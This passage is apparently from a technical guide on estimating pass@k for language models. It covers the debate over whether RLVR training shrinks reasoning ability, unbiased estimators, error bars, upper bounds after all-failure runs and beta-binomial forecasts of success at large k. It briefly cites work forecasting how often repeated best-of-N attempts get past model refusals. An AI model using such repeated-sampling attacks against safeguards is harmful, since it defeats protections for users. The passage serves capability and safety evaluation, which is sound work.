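The main dispute over large-k successes concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training described in the previous section. The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with the same models before that training. In maths, the starting models were base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. The team tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on six maths benchmarks, and other models on programming and on maths problems with pictures. They allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

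The trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On Minerva, a maths and science benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on 821 unseen problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3% over 450 steps, while its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They concluded that training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones.

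Guessing might explain this result. A base model's answers vary more, so 1,000 attempts contain more distinct guesses. Yue and colleagues addressed this objection in two ways. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess can hardly pass a full set of unit tests. They also read the reasoning behind every correct answer on maths problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. The GSM8K check is reassuring, but six AIME problems are too few to settle how much guessing contributes on hard competition problems.

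In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. When they scored answers alone, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version at large k, the number of attempts per problem. When they scored the reasoning too, the trained version stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. On Minerva, the trained version showed no improvement even by this measure.

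The judge in this experiment is also an imperfect verifier. If it approves 1% of unsound arguments, a problem with 200 lucky answers will still get about two false passes. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same argument, so they ran it several times on each argument. The trained model still scored well when they required every verdict to be favourable.

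Dragoi and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no judge. Cover@τ is the share of tasks on which p is at least τ, a threshold that the evaluator chooses. For a single task, 1 − (1 − p)^k is the integral of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) from 0 to p. Averaging over all tasks gives

pass@k = ∫ k (1 − τ)^(k−1) Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and the average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1). At k = 1, every threshold counts equally. At k = 1,000, the average threshold is about 0.1%, which is the success rate of random guessing on AIME.

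On five kinds of maths problem that differed from the training data, the starting model solved 15% of problems at a threshold of τ = 20% and 1% at τ = 80%. After one common form of reinforcement learning, it solved 23% and 12%. Thresholds this high suit people who need a reliable tool. An evaluator looking for a rare but dangerous ability would miss it at τ = 20%, and would do better to set τ just above the success rate of guessing.

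Guessing matters less when the answer is a piece of code. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to turn descriptions of programs into formal conditions, which software checked by running them. The trained model led at every k, and at 256 attempts it had solved 96.3% of the problems, against 85.7% for the starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. The starting model had already been trained on the task by supervised fine-tuning (training on example solutions), so it was not a raw base model.

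### What training gains and loses

A model's pass@256 can fall even if it has learned to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a small Qwen maths model and its trained version each made 256 attempts at each problem in five maths benchmarks. On average, 6.3% of the problems were solved only by the original and 5.4% only by the trained version.

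Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve some of the time. In their training run, the model made eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests a p of about 12.5%, at which pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

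During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number. Some of this change must be chance, because a model with a 0.1% probability of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, which raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also reports that the losses are among problems the base model rarely solves.

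Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asked whether the crossovers were statistically sound. Yang's test compares both models on the same problems and requires clear evidence that the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and behind at a larger one. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for testing so many models.

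The token limit also matters. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of them, and an unfinished answer counts as a failure. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of attempts and its trained version in 12.2%. On the same 1,000 problems, this pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. *Flat-RLVR* allowed at most 2,048 tokens, so its count of gains and losses might change with a higher limit.

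With the 32,000-token limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, Yang confirmed crossovers in two 1.5-billion-parameter models, between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment with 3,000 new problems, four reinforcement-trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning stayed ahead of the original throughout.

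Yang traces the losses to the 2% to 3% of solvable problems on which the trained model converges on a single wrong answer. The base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, one model solved the first problem 105 times and never solved the second. Because Yang scored only final answers, lucky guesses may account for part of the base models' lead. But 14 successes in 128 attempts are far too many for random guessing on AIME, so training probably removed a real ability to solve the second problem.

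The evidence now suggests that reinforcement learning makes some small models stop solving a few problems they could occasionally solve before. An evaluator who compares two models at large k should therefore fix the scoring rule and the token budget beforehand, since either can determine which model scores higher.

### Checks before trusting a rare success

The best protection is to choose tasks whose answers are hard to guess. Yue and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from their picture-based benchmarks. In a hacking challenge, an evaluator can have the model retrieve a hidden random string that is too long to guess in any realistic number of attempts. For a maths problem, the evaluator can require a formal proof. For programming tasks, the evaluator can write more tests later and run them on stored attempts without using any of the API budget.

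Rare successes are worth reading by hand, and the workload can be manageable. If an evaluator makes 1,000 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and 15 of the tasks have between one and five passes, the reviewer has at most 75 of the 100,000 attempts to read. When Brown and colleagues graded 15 correct answers to GSM8K problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 had sound reasoning and one did not. The other three were answers to the problem with the wrong answer key, mentioned in the previous section. If an API hides the model's reasoning, the evaluator can ask for a full written solution and review that.

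A guessing baseline shows how many successes to expect from luck. The evaluator asks the model to answer immediately, without reasoning, and records how often it is right. Yue and colleagues did this for AIME 2024 and discarded every problem that the model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than about 5% of tries. They kept the problems it often got right, which were probably easy. That left 18 of the 30 problems.

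Immediate answers are short, so the baseline costs little. If they are right 0.2% of the time on some problem, guessing alone would produce at least one success in 1,000 attempts 86% of the time. A single success in 1,000 attempts with full reasoning would therefore not be evidence of ability. Twenty successes would be strong evidence, because guessing would produce only about two.

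## Estimate pass@k from the attempts you have

The formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k requires p, which an evaluator never knows. The evaluator has only a record of n attempts at a task, c of which succeeded. The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to check whether any of the first k attempts succeeded. This estimate is right on average, but for a single task it can only be 0 or 1, and it ignores any attempts beyond the first k.

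### Counting subsets

The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model and the HumanEval problems. They made 200 attempts at each problem and estimated pass@k for k up to 100 with

estimate = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of k-attempt subsets with no success, and one minus the fraction is the chance that a random subset has at least one. If fewer than k attempts failed, every subset contains a success and the estimate is 1. The formula works only when k is no larger than n. Beyond that, an evaluator has to extrapolate, which the next section covers.

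The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many evaluations equals the true pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe it as the average score over all subsets of k attempts, where a subset scores 1 if it contains a success and 0 if not. All k attempts in a given subset fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the subset's expected score is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Averaging the scores leaves this expected value unchanged, even when the subsets overlap.

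Chen and colleagues prove the same thing by algebra. The chance of exactly i successes in n attempts is C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). Multiplying this by the all-failure share C(n−i, k)/C(n, k) and cancelling factorials leaves C(n−k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i). Summed over i, this becomes

(1 − p)^k × Σ C(n−k, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−k−i) = (1 − p)^k

because the terms under the sum are the probabilities of every possible number of successes in n − k attempts, and they add up to 1.

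Suppose two of 200 attempts succeeded and the evaluator wants pass@100. A random sample of 100 of these attempts leaves out the first success with probability 100/200 and, if it does, leaves out the second with probability 99/199. The probability of leaving out both is the product, 0.249, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.751.

Computing the formula directly is risky, because C(200, 100) has 59 digits and C(10,000, 1,000) has over 1,400, far too many for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Most of the factors cancel, however. *Large Language Models Meet NL2Code* (2022) gives the short form:

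estimate = 1 − ∏ (1 − k/i), with i running from n−c+1 to n

and an estimate of 1 when n − c is less than k. The product has only c factors, each between 0 and 1. In the example they are 1 − 100/199 and 1 − 100/200. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds logarithms instead, which is equally safe but takes k terms. A benchmark's score is again the mean over its tasks, so an evaluator should not pool attempts at different tasks into one n and one c.

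### What goes wrong with the plug-in estimate

Substituting c/n for p in the original formula gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which underestimates pass@k on average when k > 1. With two successes in 200 attempts, it gives 0.634 for pass@100, well below the unbiased estimate of 0.751.

If p is 1%, an evaluator with 200 attempts will see exactly two successes only 27% of the time. In that case, the plug-in estimate looks like the better of the two, because the true pass@100 is 0.634. The table also covers the other cases.

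| Successes in 200 attempts | Probability if p = 1% | Unbiased estimate of pass@100 | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.500 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 0.751 | 0.634 |
| 3 | 18.1% | 0.877 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 0.939 | 0.867 |
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 0.970 or more | 0.920 or more |
| Average | | 0.634 | 0.547 |

The plug-in estimate is nearly nine percentage points too low on average because the curve of (1 − p)^k is steep near p = 0 and flattens out as p grows. Seeing one success too few therefore lowers the estimate by more than seeing one too many raises it, which is an example of Jensen's inequality. Put another way, the plug-in formula draws k attempts from the pool with replacement, so it can draw the same failure several times, while k real attempts would all be new.

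This error makes rare successes look rarer, which is the worst direction for someone looking for dangerous abilities. It also makes scores depend on how many attempts are in the pool. With 1,000 attempts at the same task, the average plug-in estimate of pass@100 rises from 0.55 to about 0.62, although the model is no better. Chen and colleagues found that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k.

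The main problem with the plug-in formula is bias, not the "excessive variance" for which *QuestA* (2025) rejects it. In the example, the plug-in estimate varies slightly less than the unbiased one, and on a single task its typical error is about the same. The plug-in estimate does worse when an evaluator averages over many tasks. On 164 tasks that all had p = 1%, the random error would shrink to about two percentage points, but the plug-in estimate would still be nearly nine points too low.

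### How noisy the estimate is

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one evaluation. In 2025, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, complained that pass@k had no closed formula for its variance. Milletarì and Kundu supply one, derived from classical statistics. For a single task,

variance = Σ P(r) × [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], with r running from 1 to k

where P(r) is the probability that two random subsets of size k have exactly r attempts in common. The more the subsets overlap, the less independent information their average contains.

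At k = 1, two subsets coincide with probability 1/n, and the formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n, the usual variance of a success rate. At k = n, the only subset contains every attempt, so the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. Its variance is (1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^n]. With 100 attempts, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is at most five percentage points for pass@1 but can reach 50 points for pass@100.

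For a task with p = 1%, where the true pass@100 is 63%, the standard error falls as follows:

| Attempts at the task (n) | Standard error of pass@100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 48 points |
| 200 | 30 points |
| 400 | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 12 points |

When k is close to n, estimates are least reliable for hard tasks, because they depend on one or two successes. A single success in n attempts gives an estimate of k/n. With 128 attempts, that is 0.25 at k = 32 and 1 at k = 128. On a 30-problem AIME set, that one success adds 0.8 percentage points to pass@32 and 3.3 to pass@128. A false pass would add just as much.

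To estimate pass@k, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends making n attempts per task, with n between 2k and 4k. With n = 128 and k = 32, its worst-case 95% margin of error is ±1.4 percentage points on MBPP (974 problems), ±3.4 on HumanEval (164) and ±7.9 on AIME (30). If n equaled k, the worst-case margin on AIME would be about ±18 points.

Studies of 2026 differ widely in how much room they leave between k and n:

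- *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) makes eight attempts per question and reports k = 1, 2 and 4.
- *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) makes 20 attempts for checks during training and 128 for its deeper evaluations.
- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided-RLVR*, set k equal to n, with 128 attempts on AIME and AMC competition problems and 16 on larger sets of 500 problems.
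- *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of very hard mathematics problems, is the closest to an external evaluator's situation. It ran leading models through their APIs, with search and coding tools, 100 times per problem.

*Riemann-Bench* uses 100 attempts per problem, which can't support estimates beyond k = 100, although the paper describes its estimates as valid at any k. When k is near 100, the estimate for each problem is close to either 0 or 1. Setting k equal to the number of attempts does the least harm on a large benchmark, where the errors average out, and the most on a small one such as AIME.

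For a single task, an evaluator can avoid approximations by computing an exact binomial interval for p (the Clopper–Pearson interval) and converting both ends to pass@k. Two successes in 200 attempts give a 95% interval for p of 0.12% to 3.6%, which converts to 11% to 97% for pass@100. The estimates 0.751 and 0.634 both lie well inside that range. The choice of estimator matters for a benchmark's average, but with only two successes, pass@100 for a single task remains very uncertain whichever estimator is used.

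*MaP* (2025) derives a common approximation for the variance, k²(1 − p)^(2k−2) × p(1 − p)/n, which works well when n is much larger than k. For the task above, it underestimates the standard error, giving 26 points instead of 30 at n = 200 and 37 instead of 48 at n = 100.

### Few attempts or few tasks

More attempts make the estimate for each task more precise, but they give no information about tasks outside the benchmark. For a claim about only these 22 hacking challenges, the only random error comes from the limited number of attempts. An evaluator making a claim about hacking ability in general must also allow for the chance that another 22 challenges would have been easier or harder.

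For the average success rate over M tasks with n attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources:

variance = τ²/M + (average of p(1 − p)) / (nM)

Here τ² is the variance of p across tasks. More attempts per task shrink only the second term. The variance of a pass@k estimate splits the same way, with each task's 1 − (1 − p)^k in place of p and the subset variance in place of p(1 − p)/n.

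Their simulated example has 20 tasks, with values of p drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct standard error for the wider population of tasks is 7.3 points. More attempts per task would shrink the incorrect figure towards zero but barely change the correct one.

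With tasks like these, 2,000 attempts would give a standard error of about 6.5 points if spread over 20 tasks, and about 3 points if spread over 100. But spreading them over 100 tasks would leave only 20 attempts per task, too few to estimate pass@100 directly. The best way to divide a budget for measuring average performance can therefore be a poor way to find rare successes.

The simplest way to include both sources of error is to compute pass@k for each task, take the standard deviation of those values across tasks, and divide by √M. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) computes its error bars from this spread. The method assumes the tasks resemble a random sample from the population of interest. Error bars can't correct for the selection bias introduced if an evaluator picked the tasks because they looked alarming.

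### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

The bootstrap computes a confidence interval by simulation instead of a formula. It draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents, resamples whole tasks and keeps all 20 attempts at each one together. This captures the variation between tasks and needs no separate term for the noise within them.

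Redrawing individual attempts instead measures only the error from having few attempts. It is also flawed for pass@k, because the redrawn datasets have an average success rate of c/n and the simulated estimates therefore centre on the plug-in value. In the example of two successes in 200, they would centre on 0.634, while the evaluator's own estimate is 0.751.

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution describing which values of p are plausible before the test, and update it with the results. Hariri and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They recommend dropping pass@k and ranking models by the resulting estimate of average success, reported with an interval. On two maths competitions, their ranking of 11 models settled after an average of about 44 and 27 attempts per problem, while rankings by pass@k took about 70 and 49. On AIME,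 the pass@k rankings often failed to settle within the 80 attempts available.

This is good advice for finding out which model is more accurate on a typical attempt, but it is less relevant to a search for rare abilities. The reference ranking in the comparison was based on average accuracy over 80 attempts, so pass@k did worse partly because it measures something else.

The uniform prior also causes problems at large k. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, it still gives an expected pass@100 of about 50%, because under this prior very low values of p are no more common than high ones. With the Beta distribution from the earlier worked example (α = 0.3), which puts many tasks near zero, the same 100 failures give about 19%.

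Hierarchical models estimate the prior from all the tasks together, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess it. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions to the success counts, then calculate pass@k and an interval from the fitted mixture. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 recorded attempts per task, using two related measures, the average of pass@1 to pass@k and the probability that all k attempts succeed. When the evaluator had at least k attempts, averaging over subsets was more accurate than the mixture in all six comparisons. They therefore recommend averaging over subsets in that case, and using the mixture when k exceeds the number of attempts and for intervals.

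With five attempts at each of AIME 2025's 30 problems, those intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. For all 20 models tested, they contained the value from 80 attempts. This test is slightly easier than it seems, because the intervals allow for a different choice of problems, but the comparison used the same 30.

### When every attempt fails

If none of the n attempts succeeds, the unbiased estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to n. The usual error bars hide the uncertainty in that estimate. Milletarì and Kundu note that putting a success rate of zero into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that an ordinary bootstrap interval also collapses to [0, 0], because resampling from a set of failures produces only failures. An evaluator who relies on either method would report complete certainty that the model cannot do the task.

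A better approach is to ask how large p could be without making the run of failures surprising. Setting the chance of n failures, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 failures the exact bound is 2.95%. If p were that high, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success, since the chance of all 1,000 failing would be 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

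| Failures with no success | 95% upper bound on p | Pass@1,000 if p is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | practically 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

The pattern in the row for 1,000 failures holds for any number of failures. If the success rate is at its upper bound, another run of the same length has a 95% chance of including a success. So n failures in a row are weak evidence that a user who also makes n attempts will fail. To bring the upper bound on pass@k down to 50%, an evaluator needs about 4.3 times k failures in a row, and to bring it down to 5%, about 58 times k. For an attacker with 1,000 attempts, the 5% bound takes roughly 58,000 failures.

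An evaluator can also start from a worrying value of p and calculate how many consecutive failures would rule it out. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives this number as log α / log(1 − p), where α is the accepted risk of error. With α at 5%, it takes 29 failures to rule out p = 10%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%.

A planned test of this kind can easily be inconclusive. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), if p is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that all 299 attempts fail. In the other 78% of cases, at least one attempt succeeds and the evaluator cannot exclude 1% by this rule, even though the true rate is below it. All 299 attempts are likely to fail only if p is far below the threshold. At p = 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

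Testing many tasks weakens the bound on each one. If 20 tasks all had p = 2.95%, an evaluator who made 100 attempts at each would have a 64% chance of seeing only failures on at least one task. To keep the risk of any false claim across the 20 tasks to 5%, the evaluator can allow each task a risk of only 0.25%, which raises the bound after 100 failures from 2.95% to 5.8%.

Seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces this warning in medicine to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). In 1995, Eypasch and colleagues urged doctors to report upper bounds for complications that had not yet happened. *SignalCount* (2026) applies the idea to a service that estimates how many records in a database match a description. When a sample contains no matches, the service can display "fewer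 than" an upper limit instead of zero.

A report on a language model can do the same. For Claude Sonnet 3.5's 100 failures in Heelan's test, "The model cannot find this flaw" would claim too much. A fair version would be:

> The model did not find the flaw in 100 independent attempts with this prompt and these settings. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is 2.95% per attempt. This result does not rule out success by someone who makes several hundred attempts.

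Evaluators should also report the model version, prompt, tools, token budget and decoding settings, because the bound applies only to that combination. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* describes an AIME problem that a model failed in all 128 attempts under each of several standard ways of choosing its next token, then solved under a different one. The bound of about 2.3% after 128 failures applied only to the standard methods. The bound also assumes that attempts are independent. If they are correlated, 100 failures may provide no more information than ten, and the bound would be closer to 26%.

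## Predict success at more attempts than you can afford

Counting subsets of attempts gives pass@k only for k up to the number of attempts per task. Suppose an evaluator can afford 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks and wants to know what someone with 1,000 attempts per task would achieve. Kazdan and colleagues state the general problem as predicting pass@k for k far above B/m, given B attempts to spread over m tasks. Here B is 2,000, m is 100, and k is 1,000, which is 50 times B/m. Any answer depends on an assumption about the tasks that the model has not yet solved.

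### Why a straight line fails

The most common method is to estimate pass@k for every k the data allow, plot the estimates on logarithmic scales, and extend the best-fitting straight line. In the version that Kazdan and colleagues test, both pass@k and k are on logarithmic scales, and the line can rise past 100%. In the earlier Beta example (α = 0.3, β = 1), coverage is 23% at one attempt and 56% at ten. A straight line through those two points multiplies coverage by 2.4 for each tenfold increase in attempts, which gives 136% at 100 attempts, while the true value is 77.5%. Kazdan and colleagues also saw forecasts above 100% on real data and had to cap them at 100% before measuring the errors.

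Brown's formula takes a second logarithm and so stays below 100%, but it shares the method's other faults. Ordinary regression assumes that each point on the plot is a separate observation, but every estimate for a task comes from the same count of successes, so anyone who knows the estimate of pass@5 can usually work out the estimate of pass@50. A hundred points on the curve therefore contain far less information than a hundred separate observations would. Ordinary regression also assumes that all points are equally noisy, but on hard tasks the estimates are much noisier when k is close to the number of attempts.

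Even with perfect data, a small budget may show the wrong part of the curve. Kazdan and colleagues give the case of an unsolved share that is the sum of two power laws, one large and falling fast, the other small and falling slowly. Take

unsolved(k) = 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.2

The unsolved share is 90% after one attempt and 14.3% after ten. A straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 0.36% after 1,000 attempts. The true value is 2.6%, about seven times as high, because by then the second term makes up nearly all of the total.

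### The binned fit and its bias

Schaeffer and colleagues moved from fitting the curve to fitting the distribution of p across tasks. A Beta density is usually zero or infinite at p = 0, the estimated success rate for any task with no successes, so they could not fit the density directly to the estimates. Instead, they divided the range of p into bins and chose the distribution that best matched the number of tasks in each bin. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of regression's, and it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts to match regression's accuracy.

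Kazdan and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, found that the binned fit has a bias of its own. They simulated 10,000 tasks with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 and made 100 attempts at each. The fitted distribution put too many tasks near zero, which they attribute to bins that are wider for smaller values. On real benchmarks, the method consistently predicted too little success at large k. (Schaeffer and colleagues had used it only to estimate the slope of the curve, and Kazdan's team extended it to predict pass@k itself.)

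Another weakness of fitting a distribution to estimated success rates is that it treats each estimate as exact, as Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. If a task has a true success rate of 25%, four attempts will all fail 32% of the time, and the fit will then treat the task as nearly impossible.

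### Fitting the counts directly

Kazdan and colleagues avoid both problems by fitting the counts of successes, with no bins and no estimated rates. They assume that each task's p comes from a Beta distribution with unknown α and β. If a task gets b attempts, the chance of exactly s successes is the binomial probability averaged over that distribution:

Pr(s successes in b attempts) = C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β)

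where B is again the constant from the Beta density. This is the beta-binomial distribution. A task with no successes now causes no difficulty. Its probability is B(α, β + b)/B(α, β), which allows for every value of p that could have produced b failures.

The method then has two steps:

1. Multiply these probabilities over all tasks to get the likelihood of the whole record, and have a computer find the α and β that make it largest.
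2. Put the fitted values into the formula for coverage, pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), for whatever k is of interest.

Because the formula takes a separate b for each task, the tasks need not all have the same number of attempts.

Feng and colleagues developed a similar method and offer a shortcut for the second step. Once α is known, and if the evaluator has made n attempts at every task, the unsolved share at a larger number N is roughly

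unsolved(N) ≈ unsolved(n) × (n/N)^α

With α = 0.3 and 22.5% of tasks unsolved after 100 attempts, this gives 11.3% unsolved after 1,000, which matches the exact Beta calculation. Because the shortcut starts from a measured value, it corrects for some of the mismatch between the real tasks and a Beta distribution. In a simulation with 159 tasks, Feng and colleagues could estimate α and β almost as well from 50 attempts per task as from 1,000.

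### Where to spend the next attempt

Coverage at large k depends on the hardest tasks, so Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far. If several tasks tie, they choose the one with the fewest attempts, and they break any remaining tie at random.

Suppose there are four tasks, A to D, and a budget of 16 attempts. One possible course of events is:

| Attempts | Task | Reason | Result |
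|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C, D in turn | None has any attempts yet | A and B succeed, C and D fail |
| 5–6 | C, then D | No successes, one attempt each | Both fail |
| 7 | C | Tied with D, chosen at random | Success |
| 8–16 | D | The only task without a success | Nine failures |

A and B each had one success in one attempt, C had one in three, and D had none in 11. An equal split would have given D four attempts. The 95% upper bound on D's success rate is 24% after 11 failures; it would have been 53% after four.

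The raw success rates are now misleading, since A and B have rates of 100% only because the evaluator stopped after one success. The likelihood is still valid because the rule chooses tasks using only past results, so it adds no factor that depends on α or β.

The four tasks in this record are too few to determine α and β, and a real forecast needs many more. If α = β = 1, the four results have probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/12, and their product is 0.0052. If α = β = 0.3, the product is 0.0085, so the second pair fits better, but only by a factor of 1.6. Yet predicted coverage at 100 attempts is 99% with the first pair and 87.5% with the second.

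Running attempts one after another would be slow through an API, so an evaluator can instead work in rounds, sending one attempt for every unsolved task at the same time. As long as any task remains unsolved, this produces the same allocation as the rule. Meir and colleagues recommend this method for solving the most tasks.

The theoretical case for the rule is looser than the practical one. For a simpler estimator, which plugs observed success rates into the formula for pass@k, Kazdan and colleagues prove that the best number of attempts for a task is proportional to

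√( p (1 − p)^(2k−1) )

when the number of attempts is large. At k = 1,000 this peaks at p = 0.05%, and a task with p = 1% should get only about one three-thousandth as many attempts as a task at the peak. But a task with p = 10⁻⁶ should also get few, about one fourteenth as many, whereas the rule keeps sending attempts to a hopeless task until the budget runs out. Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that the benefit carries over to their own estimator.

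Other goals call for different allocations. At k = 1 the formula becomes √(p(1 − p)), which favours tasks that the model solves about half the time. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses part of the budget on a pilot to learn which tasks vary most, then applies this classical rule, known as Neyman allocation, to estimate average success. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) aims to solve as many tasks as possible, and gives each attempt to the task where it adds the most expected coverage. That approach soon stops sampling tasks that look hopeless, which are the most important ones to measure for a forecast at large k.

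### How accurate the forecasts were

Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on Brown's records for MATH and CodeContests, and on similar data about requests that models should refuse. They drew small samples from these records, forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000, and compared the forecasts with the results of all 10,000 attempts per problem. One comparison used samples of 10,000 attempts in total, or about 80 per problem. Regression did worst and often diverged. The new method had the smallest error at almost every budget and every k, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

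They plot the errors on real benchmarks but tabulate them only for a simulation. The simulation had 64 tasks, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a budget of 256 attempts, or four per task. The target was pass@1,000. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Fit | Allocation | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned beta | Equal | 0.030204 | 17 points |
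| Binned beta | Hardest task first | 0.002609 | 5 points |
| Beta-binomial | Equal | 0.000017 | 0.4 points |
| Beta-binomial | Hardest task first | 0.000006 | 0.2 points |

Most of the improvement comes from the beta-binomial fit. Adding the new allocation helps much less, and the confidence intervals for the two allocations overlap. The simulation was also an easy test, because an even spread of success rates is itself a Beta distribution and the true pass@1,000 is about 99.9%. According to Kazdan and colleagues, adaptive allocation helps most when a benchmark has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. If most tasks are hard, there are few spare attempts to reassign, so it does about as well as an equal split.

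Feng and colleagues report a comparable result on attempts to get past models' refusals. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* tests the beta-binomial more stringently. It fits the beta-binomial to the results that 64 attempts per task would produce in Brown's data without sampling noise, then forecasts the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Any error must then come from the assumption of a Beta distribution.

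| Model and benchmark | Unsolved at 1,000 attempts, from the full data | Forecast from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, CodeContests | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.001% |

The first three forecasts are slightly pessimistic about the model. For GSM8K, the forecast of the unsolved share is about 200 times too low. The model solved one problem in that set only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A Beta distribution that fits the easy problems assigns almost no probability to such an outlier. The error in coverage is only 0.2 percentage points, so the forecast would look excellent by mean squared error, but not to an evaluator who cares about that one problem.

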